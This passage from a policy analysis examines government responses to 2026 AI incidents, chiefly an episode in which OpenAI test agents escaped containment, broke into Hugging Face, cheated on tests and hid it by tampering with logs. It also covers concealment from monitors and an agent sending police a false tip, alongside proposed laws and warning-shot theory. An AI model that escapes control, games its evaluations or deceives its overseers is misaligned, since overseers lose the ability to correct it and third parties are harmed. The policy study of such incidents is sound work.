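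Some critics would prefer crisis laws to expire. The law professor Roberta Romano recommends more "sunset" clauses, which end a law on a set date unless it is renewed, so that legislators can reconsider it after tempers cool (The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Breakdown in the United States*). Sunset clauses have a mixed record. Sixteen provisions of the Patriot Act had expiry dates, and in 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. The Superfund tax expired because its supporters could not win a vote to renew it, and the clean-up fund had run down by 2003. A sunset clause may therefore remove a useful policy with weak supporters more easily than a bad one with strong supporters.

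### When waiting would have been better

Waiting does the least harm when an agency already has the power to make a rule later and nothing dangerous will happen in the meantime. Moving FEMA into the Department of Homeland Security could easily have waited for the 9/11 Commission, which reported in 2004. The security measures that followed the crash of TWA Flight 800 could have waited until investigators knew that a fuel tank had exploded.

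Waiting is riskier when a measure needs a new law and a well-organised industry opposes it. The oil-spill fund would probably have failed again if Congress had put off the question until the public lost interest. In 2010 the Senate put off its offshore drilling bill, and the liability cap stayed in place. An agency that already has the power to act can also wait too long, as the FAA did with its rule on screening companies.

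Legislators can sometimes avoid the choice by voting quickly on who must act, by when and with what money, and leaving the technical rules until investigators have reported. Balleisen and colleagues favour permanent investigative agencies partly for this reason. The usual model is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes and has experts ready on the day of an accident, so nobody has to appoint a commission first. In 2001, though, thousands of aircraft had the same weak cockpit door, and there was no good reason to wait even for an investigation.

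## How have governments responded to the AI incidents of 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task without waiting for instructions at each step. By early December, the breach had led to bills, hearings, subpoenas and lawsuits, but Congress had not passed a law in response. California had adopted two laws that its legislature had been considering for more than a year before the breach.

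OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, with some of their safeguards switched off. In its first account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had got out of the test environment and onto the internet, guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broken in to get them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, alongside GPT-5.6 Sol. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had altered its public models or datasets.

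### What people knew before July

California had legislated on frontier models, the most advanced AI systems, ten months before the breach. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill because he thought it judged models by size without enough regard to whether companies used them in risky settings, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). He then asked a group of academics for advice, and their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended that companies disclose their safety practices and report incidents, and that outsiders test their models. The report drew partly on the history of tobacco and oil companies, which had evidence of harm that the public lacked, and argued that governments need not wait to observe a harm before acting.

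Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. It requires certain developers to publish their safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. No major AI accident had occurred before it, so the law fits the evidence hypothesis, although it was milder than the bill Newsom had vetoed. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, but it takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 added a requirement for independent audits.

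At the federal level, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act in June 2026. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, the draft took up the Illinois idea of independent audits, and President Trump signed an executive order on oversight of the most powerful models the same week. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft could override all three state laws. The House Homeland Security Committee's *AI, Cybersecurity Leaders Stress the Need for US Leadership* (2026) records a hearing that month on AI and the security of critical infrastructure. In late June, Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill to make developers report safety incidents.

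The general danger was public knowledge. OpenAI's account of the breach cites tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute showing that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol could sustain long, complex cyber operations.

The more specific warnings stayed inside OpenAI. In a technical report published on 26 August, the company acknowledged that one of its teams had seen agents reaching the internet without permission about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June. On-call staff traced the alarm to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, and decided they did not need to stop the evaluation. OpenAI wrote that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reported that the behaviour had emerged more than two months before the breach, and that OpenAI blamed its models' training as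 much as its security.

People noticed a precursor and continued as before, as they had with the Davis-Besse incident before Three Mile Island. But inspectors at the nuclear regulator knew about Davis-Besse, whereas no government seems to have known what OpenAI's staff had seen.

SB 53 would probably not have required OpenAI to report that agents were using a message board. Under that law, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could reasonably have concluded in June that the agents' behavior met neither test.

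### What the breach added

OpenAI concluded that the abilities researchers had measured in tests "do apply in real-world settings". This had been open to doubt because test environments are undefended and simpler than a company's actual network.

The breach also showed how agents might behave in large numbers. Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and investigated the breach, told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. Some 1,200 of them joined the message board and about 700 took part in the attack (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The agents had found ways to cheat on the tests and then spent days trying to hide it, partly by interfering with logs.

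People interpreted the Hugging Face attack differently. OpenAI's first account described models that were "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal, whereas Painter called the attack an offshoot of a much more ambitious one. OpenAI later found that its own training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around their restrictions. One can therefore blame poor isolation of the test, bad training or the decision to let the evaluation run on, and each explanation leads to a different remedy. As after the Columbine shootings, the event drew wide attention, but people still disagreed about its cause.

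The breach meets most of Birkland's conditions for a focusing event. It was sudden, harmed a definable victim, and showed that worse harm was possible. Officials and the public learned of it at about the same time, although OpenAI knew before either. It is less clear whether such events are still rare. Within weeks, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. In October, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, Anthropic's models tried to get into government sites, and one sent Philadelphia police a false homicide tip. OpenAI's agents had hacked government websites too. So far, the repeated incidents have kept attention on the problem, as Kingdon would have expected, rather than dulling it, as Birkland feared.

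### The AI Kill Switch Act

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Moran and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917). It would require large AI companies to maintain the ability to restrict or shut down their models, and to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. After such an incident, the department could order a shutdown and fine a company up to $20 million a day for disobeying.

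The posted draft of Lieu and Moran's "AI Kill Switch" bill is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion and eight days before OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026). The breach gave them an example for a bill they had already written. Lieu promoted the bill as a response to a model that had "gone rogue and escaped its guardrails", according to his office's *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*.

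The bill's early drafting probably explains why it appears not to cover the breach. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) counts an event as a "covered incident" only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately probing a system for weaknesses. OpenAI's agents escaped during a structured test, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) and TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* both report the problem.

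Lieu and Moran could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", so the exclusion stopped applying once the agents escaped theirs, before they reached Hugging Face. But the bill also excludes "other structured testing", which it does not define, and the agents broke into Hugging Face to pass OpenAI's test. A company facing fines of $2 million a day would argue that the break-in was part of such testing.

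Broadband Breakfast adds that the bill covers systems offered to third parties, and that OpenAI had not released the research model. This objection seems weaker. The bill applies to companies that sell access to a powerful model and earn at least $500 million from it, but it defines the technology only by the cost of the computing used to train it, which must exceed $100 million. In any case, GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved.

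The breach would probably count as a covered incident if the bill did not exclude testing, because the definition includes a model concealing its actions from a monitoring system, which is roughly what Painter described. Removing the few words that exclude testing would therefore fix the definition, though companies would object that they must be free to provoke bad behaviour in the laboratory. A better exclusion might apply only while the model stays inside the test.

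A kill switch would not have corrected the main failure, because OpenAI's staff could have stopped the evaluation on 27 June and decided not to. The bill's reporting duty addresses this failure better than its shutdown power, but only if the duty applies to tests.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on the same day as the kill-switch bill, with two more sponsors from each party. It grew out of their June draft, so work on it had also begun before the breach. Trahan told Nextgov/FCW (*Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models*, 2026) that the attack could be the first in a series of escalating accidents.

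The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes a proposal that would require large developers to publish a safety framework, have an outside auditor check each year that they follow it, and report serious incidents to a new official in the Commerce Department. The largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years, would also need continuous assessment by a licensed independent body. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, at first for up to 45 days.

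The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) fits the breach better because it lists "loss of control" of a model as a critical safety incident, without requiring an injury, as SB 53 does, or excluding testing, as H.R. 9917 does. Its only exemption for evaluations covers a model that deceives its developer during a test designed to elicit deception. But the bill's definitions do not explain what loss of control means, and OpenAI's staff might not have thought in June that they had lost control of anything.

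The main dispute is about state law. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in the areas it covers, and its summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Lieu wants federal rules to set a minimum and says he would reject a bill that stopped states from exceeding it. In November Trahan published an outline that would let states keep stricter rules, but Obernolte had not agreed to the change.

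The same dispute held up the oil-spill bill for 14 years, and the states won it after the Exxon Valdez spill. Trahan's outline also moves toward the states' position, but her party had just won control of Congress, which may explain the change better than the breach does.

As of 9 September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed only the bill's referral to two committees. H.R. 9917 was still in committee on 26 November.

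### Hearings, subpoenas and lawsuits

Senators moved more slowly than the House sponsors. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation of OpenAI on 10 September, seven weeks after the disclosure and two weeks after OpenAI published its report on its missed warnings. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) suggests that lawmakers were also reacting to Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned that week and said the leading companies cared more about beating their rivals than about safety.

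Hawley's subcommittee held its hearing on 30 September. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to appear. Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, told the senators that the recent incidents were "our warning shots", meaning incidents short of catastrophe that could convince people of a larger danger. He wanted independent evaluations throughout a model's development. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, recommended strict liability when AI agents cause injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure, so that companies would pay for the harm whether or not they had been careless. Hawley favoured a similar rule.

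The senators disagreed more about China than about the breach. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, argued that China would not pause if the United States did, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, had a similar worry. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that a government that tightly controls its internet would allow rogue agents in its economy. Oil companies had no equally powerful argument against regulation after a spill, because nobody could claim that safer tankers would help a rival power win.

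The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, already had the power to investigate. It confirmed on 30 September that it was looking into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). Two weeks later it sent both companies subpoenas for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It is unclear whether the breach prompted the inquiry. The *New York Post*, which first reported the inquiry, said it had been under way for months, and CBS News dates its start only to the summer. The FTC's powers also fit the problem poorly, because they are meant to protect consumers and the victim was another company. That is probably why the FTC asked for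 marketing material as well.

The states have used similar laws. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI about the breach in August, and eight states sued the company in October, alleging that it violated consumer-protection laws. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a campaign group, had sued in California on 29 September, seeking a court order to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's computers without permission. OpenAI calls that suit "completely without merit". A court could impose the first binding restriction to result from the breach, but cases like these often take years.

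### California's audit laws and the White House accord

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September. SB 813 lets the state recognise independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 sets up a compulsory register of people who audit AI systems for compliance with state law. The software industry's trade association objected that California was creating its own regime while national and international standards were still developing, but OpenAI supported both bills.

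The laws regulate auditors rather than AI companies. Developers do not have to be audited, although an audit may reduce their legal liability, and auditors need not register until January 2029, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. The timing of the laws does not show that the breach led to them. Their sponsors had introduced both bills in February 2025, and California governors usually sign bills in September because the legislature finishes its work at the end of August.

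Newsom's executive order of 18 September is better evidence of an effect. In it, he brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year and asked a group of experts how to strengthen the state's existing AI laws. He also raised the possibility of placing verification staff inside AI companies and of a kill switch that the government could check. These ideas went well beyond the laws he had signed nine days earlier. By then, though, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the whole industry to slow down, which may also have influenced the order.

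At the end of September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety that relies largely on internal and external auditors. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) notes that the accord leaves open the possibility of later regulation, but Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself.

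The companies could act on their own. In July OpenAI tightened its infrastructure controls, which slowed its research somewhat, and shut down the research model involved. It paused some work on other models and held back its Astra model, which it began releasing in early September. At the end of that month it delayed another launch over safety concerns. American electricity companies made a more lasting change after Three Mile Island by founding INPO, their inspection body. The AI companies have a similar motive, since one company's accident could bring rules for all of them, but they have not created a comparable body.

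### The election and the Nvidia scandal

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Because the question combined the two subjects, the poll does not separate voters who were thinking about rogue agents from those thinking about electricity bills. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, which suggests that many were thinking about electricity bills.

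An AP-NORC poll in September found that 64 per cent of American adults thought AI was developing "too fast", and eight in ten thought it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Without answers to the same questions from before July, we cannot tell how much the breach changed people's minds.

Attention then turned to computer chips. On 29 October the *New York Times* reported that US intelligence officials believed a former executive of a Singapore data-centre company was a Chinese intelligence asset with close ties to Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. Huang acknowledged an affair with her, resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later after Trump lobbied the board. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how members of both parties then pressed to add limits on chip sales to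 China to the annual defence bill.

The Commerce Department issued a rule on 16 November to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in data centres abroad, 18 days after the first story. By contrast, no federal agency had written a rule on AI agents nearly four months after OpenAI's disclosure. Part of the reason is that Commerce already controls chip exports, much as the Interior Department already regulated drilling in 2010, whereas no agency has clear power to set safety rules for AI models. Commerce may also have been preparing the rule before the scandal. At least one of the bills members wanted to attach to the defence bill, the Chip Security Act, dates from May 2025.

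The scandal drew some attention away from AI safety, but Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, used Huang's conduct to argue that technology executives cannot police themselves, which is also an argument against relying on the accord. Committees have limited time, however, and the year-end defence bill was the most likely way to pass any AI measure in 2026. By early December, a measure on chip exports had the best chance of being included.

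### The record in early December

| Response | Was it under way before OpenAI's disclosure? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Yes, the draft is dated 13 July | In committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, as a June draft | No vote yet, and Trahan is rewriting it |
| California's audit laws | Yes, since February 2025 | Signed, with registration compulsory by 2029 |
| California's executive order | No | Issued, and the state is carrying it out |
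| FTC inquiry | Unclear, it began in the summer | Subpoenas sent |
| Hawley's investigation | No | One hearing held |
| White House accord | No | Signed, but voluntary |

Attention has been high and has outlasted a single news cycle, partly because new incidents kept happening. In November more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI safety caucus, which plans to help investigate the causes of future AI failures. Incoming Democratic chairs have promised more hearings.

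Congress has adopted nothing, and California's two laws do not require AI companies to do anything new. Both were also under way before the breach, which is evidence against the event hypothesis. The two House bills broadly fit the release hypothesis because their main ideas had already been written down, but neither has passed.

Even less has happened on funding. H.R. 9917 contains no money for the department that would write its rules and inspect AI companies, and the summary of the FRONTIER Act mentions none. In 2024, a bipartisan Senate group recommended that the government spend at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safety, but Congress did little about it.

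Implementation has hardly started. SB 53 is in force, but it took effect before the breach. California has not yet opened its register of auditors, and the accord depends on what the companies choose to do.

It is still early by the standard of the Oil Pollution Act, which Congress passed almost 17 months after the Exxon Valdez spill. The same interval after the Hugging Face breach would end in December 2027. The new Democratic majorities make a bill more likely to reach a vote, but they are well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, and Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected to their fourth-highest post in November, wants the kill-switch bill passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If it is not, he will have to reintroduce it and could then correct its definition of an incident.

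## Should anyone plan on an AI warning shot?

By the autumn of 2026 several people had called that year's AI incidents warning shots, but they drew different lessons. *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026) quotes Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, who took the Hugging Face breach as a warning "to not make them smarter". Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, concluded that companies and governments should do more to secure the systems, according to *Google Deepmind’s Hassabis calls AI hacks ‘early warning shots’* (The Indian Express, 2026).

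Planning on a warning shot means expecting a limited disaster to persuade governments to act in time to prevent a much larger one.

### Rival definitions

In the Senate, Hobbhahn used "warning shot" broadly to mean an alarming incident short of catastrophe. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) collects several alternatives. Under one definition, a warning shot is a global catastrophe that lowers the risk of extinction by making people worry about later catastrophes. A "fire alarm" is an event, harmful or not, that makes it common knowledge that action is due and socially acceptable. A "warning sign" is any event that increases concern about an existential risk. A "Sputnik moment", named after the Soviet satellite of 1957, makes a country realise that a competitor has a technology it lacks.

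The breach was a warning sign, but it was far too small to be a warning shot in the strict sense. It could also become a Sputnik moment, in which evidence of how powerful AI has become convinces a government to build it faster.

The strict definition is circular, a problem Birkland avoided by speaking of *potential* focusing events. Sceptics add that people infer, rather than observe, that an event is a "warning shot". For example, an October editorial in The Korea Times, *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026), considered the same incidents from that year as Soares but attributed them to flaws in oversight and engineering that companies could reduce with known security practices.

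### The hopeful case

Chatham House, a London research institute, argues that progress on binding international rules for AI has stalled and that breaking the deadlock will probably take a major disruption. In a crisis, authority tends to concentrate for a while, so officials can get past people who would normally block a decision.

Chatham House compares three crises. The financial crisis of 2007–08 hit all the major economies at once, and their central banks and finance ministries already had experts and legal powers. Governments made the G20 their main forum for economic cooperation and set up the Financial Stability Board. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and disrupted British hospitals. Britain centralised its response to cyber crises, but little international policy followed because no international body had jurisdiction.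 COVID-19 killed millions but led to few lasting international arrangements. Chatham House blames disputes over the virus's origin, distrust of experts and the World Health Organization's lack of enforcement powers.

It concludes that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules when the problem is undeniable, all the major powers suffer equally, people already trust the experts, and existing bodies can coordinate a response. Chernobyl met the last condition, since the IAEA already had the staff to draft the conventions that followed. By these standards the Hugging Face breach was unlikely to lead to a treaty, because it harmed one company and AI has no equivalent of the IAEA, though governments do trust experts on cybersecurity.

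Three cases cannot show which condition matters most, and Chatham House knew how each crisis had ended before it looked for the reasons. It also says that Chernobyl pushed governments to adopt conventions that Cold War tensions had blocked, but governments had not tried and failed to turn the IAEA's earlier guidelines into treaties. The ozone agreements suggest that a sudden crisis isn't always necessary.

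The amount of harm doesn't predict the response either. For decades, American government researchers left hundreds of black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, untreated for syphilis. After the press revealed this in 1972, Congress passed the National Research Act of 1974, which led to ethics boards for federally funded research on people. By contrast, AI Impacts found in 2023 that the suspicion that COVID-19 came from a laboratory had brought no significant policy change. But lists of such events can overstate their influence. AI Impacts counts the Vienna Convention among the results of the ozone hole, although countries signed it two months before scientists reported the hole.

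### The sceptical case

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development think their side relies too much on warning shots. They argue that an event convinces only people who already understand what it would mean. Suppose an AI system that controls intensive-care equipment decides that its patients would be better off dead and kills several thousand of them. One hospital might blame a power cut and another a faulty software update, while lawyers offer explanations that protect their clients. By the time investigators found the real cause, many people would have made up their minds or lost interest.

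Small incidents can also look ridiculous. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, threatened users. Microsoft adjusted it, and the threats became a joke. Because a warning shot does little harm, people can reply that nothing terrible happened, much as participants did in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments on near misses. Each patch may make the next incident seem more normal.

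The Hugging Face breach partly answers the first objection, because OpenAI admitted its models' role within five days of Hugging Face's announcement. But OpenAI had the records and chose to publish. If a criminal used a model that anyone can download, there might be no such disclosure.

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 harmed nobody, but it showed many people how fast AI was advancing. Several governments then set up AI safety institutes, and a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain produced a non-binding declaration. A demonstration can therefore lead governments to create institutions, though this one did not lead to a treaty.

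### Eight conditions

Advocates of halting AI development have turned these doubts into eight conditions that they think a warning shot must meet to bring about an effective response. The table's columns on a pandemic and a cyberattack follow their reasoning, and the last column applies the same conditions to the breach.

| Condition | Pandemic that AI helped to cause | AI-assisted attack on power, water or fuel | Hugging Face breach |
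|---|---|---|---|
| It is likely to happen | Plausible | Yes, attacks without AI already have | It happened |
| It comes early enough | Doubtful, as it could overwhelm governments while AI advances | Probably | Probably |
| People feel it | Yes | Yes, if services stop | Weakly |
| It is sudden | Yes | Doubtful, as attacks may increase gradually | Yes |
| It is unexpected | Yes | Doubtful, after years of warnings | For most people |
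| People blame AI | Doubtful, as the origin may stay unknown | Probably | Yes |
| People turn against further AI development | Doubtful, as AI would help find treatments | Doubtful, as AI would help with defence | Partly |
| A response is ready | Not assessed | Not assessed | Bills existed, but Congress passed none |

The advocates also considered military uses, such as much better drone software, and concluded that a government would probably want more AI after seeing it win battles.

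An event with an independent 80 per cent chance of meeting each of the eight conditions would have only a 17 per cent chance of meeting them all (0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17). This figure overstates the difficulty because the conditions tend to occur together. A sudden attack, for instance, is more likely to be unexpected. Some conditions also aren't strictly necessary, since the ozone hole prompted action without being sudden.

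The checklist also measures success by what its creators want. Halting AI development would require the public to become hostile to it, but a law on incident reporting could pass with much less hostility.

### Why fear may not slow a race

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) argues that a warning shot could frighten everybody without slowing the competition. Tan's model has two countries racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human intellectual work. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and yields a prize worth V, and the other country gets a share S of it. If the system is unsafe, both countries suffer a loss D.

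- Leader's payoff = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower's payoff = SπV − (1 − π)D

A country deploys if it would rather lead than follow. The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same either way, so leading is better whenever V is greater than I / ((1 − 2S)π), however large D is.

Suppose the prize is worth 8, the loser gets nothing, and the system has a 50% chance of being safe. Deploying reduces a country's payoff by 1, and a disaster would reduce each country's payoff by 10. The leader expects 4 − 5 − 1 = −2 and the follower expects −5, so deploying has a negative expected payoff but is still better than coming second. If a warning shot convinces both countries that a disaster would reduce their payoffs by 100, the expected payoffs become −47 and −50, and the leader is still better off by 3.

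The "suicide region" is Tan's term for the range of prizes for which countries deploy at an expected loss. In this example it runs from 2 to 12, and the greater fear of disaster extends it to 102. Fear can even speed up the race if each country thinks its own system would be safer than its rival's, because the worse the disaster looks, the more each wants to deploy first.

The result depends on the assumption that if one country waits, the other will deploy. If both could wait, each would choose zero over −2 and hold back. Tan discusses a 2025 RAND Corporation model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the two countries choose whether to race. Cooperation can be stable in that model when the cost of a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan replies that the race has already begun, so each side must take the other's acceleration for granted. The two models therefore differ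 mainly in whether the United States and China can still choose not to race.

Tan also treats a warning shot as evidence of how bad a disaster would be. The Hugging Face breach was more informative about how often control fails, which bears on π. If both countries cut their estimate of π from 0.5 to 0.25, the prize needed to make leading worthwhile would rise from 2 to 4, which would slow the race a little. But the prize needed to break even would rise from 12 to 34, so the dangerous range would still grow.

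Tan proposes changing the payoffs in three ways:

- **Liability.** A developer would deposit money before deployment and lose it by deploying without an independent safety certificate. To make the leader as cautious as the two countries' joint interest requires, the deposit must be twice D, which Tan admits nobody could pay if D is global ruin. Smaller deposits would still help. Tan's formula charges the deposit only if the system proves unsafe, whereas the scheme as described takes it from any uncertified deployer. On the second version, a deposit of 10 would be enough in the example, instead of 20.
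- **Sharing the prize.** If the loser were guaranteed about 45 per cent, leading would no longer be tempting enough to justify the risk in the example.
- **Verification.** A leader who could see that its rival was far behind could afford to slow down. But a country that saw its rival about to finish might rush out an unsafe system.

Tan accepts that a warning shot could work if it was severe enough to make governments adopt such rules. The hopeful case also relies on fear leading to policy. This is easier within one country, where a legislature can bind all the competing companies at once.

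### How well do past hazards compare?

An oil spill gives television stations pictures of ruined beaches, but a break-in at a software company gives them very little to show. The comet impacts on Jupiter helped to produce a vote in Congress even though they harmed nobody, because people could see them. AI incidents could be just as vivid if somebody recorded what the agents did and explained it.

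The technical cause of an AI incident may be hard to establish, but governments can act without knowing it. They adopted the Chernobyl conventions before most of them knew about the fault in the control rods, because they only had to agree that the Soviet Union should have warned them. Safety rules require a better understanding of the cause, and a rule based on one of the competing explanations of the Hugging Face breach might not address the others.

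An easy fix makes reform more likely but also smaller. After Three Mile Island, telling operators to leave the emergency pumps running was cheap and addressed their main mistake. Better isolation of AI tests would also be cheap. If the danger comes from poor engineering, as The Korea Times believes, isolation would fix much of it. If the danger comes from the goals that models acquire in training, isolation would only hide the problem, and politicians might think they had solved it. One way to tell which explanation is right is to see whether agents keep exceeding their instructions after companies improve containment.

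The comparison is weakest on speed. Most of the American reactors running two years after Three Mile Island had been running before it, so the new rules still fitted them. The main technical rule after Deepwater Horizon came six years after the accident. The Indian Express reports Hassabis's view that AI incidents could become major within the next couple of years without more work on security. If he is right, a rule that took six years would come too late and might apply to systems that nobody used any more.

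Small reactor accidents often have the same causes as large ones, as Davis-Besse showed. The incidents of 2026 suggest that AI also produces small failures first, which makes it less like the hazards that worried Wiener most, which have no smaller version. But a more capable system might behave well until nobody could stop it. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a scenario in which a system can tell when its developers are testing it, but they cannot tell whether its good behaviour is sincere. A long period without incidents could then mean that AI had become either safer or better at concealment, which OpenAI's agents have already attempted.

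### The wrong response

A warning shot could also strengthen people whose plans have little to do with it. From 1997 a group of American conservatives campaigned for the overthrow of Saddam Hussein. George W. Bush ran for president promising a "humble" foreign policy, and his first advisers disagreed about how far to use American power. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the advisers who wanted to remove hostile governments prevailed. The public was not demanding an invasion of Iraq until the administration argued for one.

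On this account, a shock empowers the faction whose general outlook it seems to confirm, even if nobody in that faction predicted it. Others put more weight on oil, and one war cannot establish a rule. But an AI disaster could help those who want a faster race with China, or government control of the leading companies, whatever caused it.

AI Impacts lists mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep among the events that contributed to European opposition to genetically modified crops in the late 1990s, and to a de facto moratorium that followed. It rates the relevance of both as low because neither involved a genetically modified crop. Opponents of the crops still got the policy they wanted, so a mismatch between event and policy is not always a failure for campaigners.

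### What can people prepare?

The oil-spill fund of 1990 and the instruction to leave the emergency pumps running are strong evidence that a proposal can pass quickly after an event if it is already finished. Drafters should test their definitions against plausible incidents. Doing so might have exposed the gap in the AI Kill Switch Act.

A common record of near misses would let governments see a pattern before a disaster, as Norway's did before its 2004 reform. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents took unauthorised action against real people or projects in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. The institute had given the agents internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the figure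 is not a failure rate for ordinary products. On 16 October three US agencies published voluntary practices that define such "control incidents", but countries still lack a shared format for reporting them.

Officials can agree in advance on thresholds that state which incidents they must act on, so that they don't have to argue about it during a crisis. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) wrote eight criteria and applied them to ten incidents, some of them only alleged. The criteria include whether AI was a cause, whether the developer lost control, how severe the harm was, whether it crossed borders and whether the incident was a near miss. Under these criteria, five incidents warranted an international response, two warranted an alert and three warranted no action.

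The criteria worked best on sudden, severe events such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign, and less well on harm that accumulates. Users of the Grok chatbot made nonconsensual sexual images of people at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. No single image would have met the threshold, so Gomez and colleagues had to assess the images together.

They found the same weakness in existing laws, along with three others:

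- Most triggers require proof of harm. Under California's SB 53, as they read it, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) counts only after it has led to death, injury or property damage.
- Some definitions are too vague to test. The EU's AI Act covers infringements of fundamental rights, but a developer cannot easily detect one in its data.
- The laws look for separate events and miss continuous harm. OpenAI estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Gomez and colleagues suggest setting a normal level for such harms and reporting unusual rises, as banks do with fraud.

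Ten incidents are a small sample, and other assessors might have classified them differently. Gomez and colleagues classify both the Grok images and the harm to ChatGPT users as serious enough to escalate, although they report that neither reached the required severity in any category on their scale. They seem to have relied on judgement in these two cases. They still found gaps that a legislature could close before an incident. The breach would probably have met their criterion for loss of control, which does not require harm.

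Researchers can publicly demonstrate what an AI system does without letting it hurt anyone. The evidence that this could prompt action is indirect. Experiments by Rachit Dubey and others suggest that people see more urgency in a yes-or-no record, such as whether a lake froze each winter, than in a gradual temperature curve. A list of tasks that AI agents could not do last year might similarly be clearer than a rising score. Governments also took nuclear weapons seriously before anyone had exploded one, but they were at war and expected an enemy to build them.

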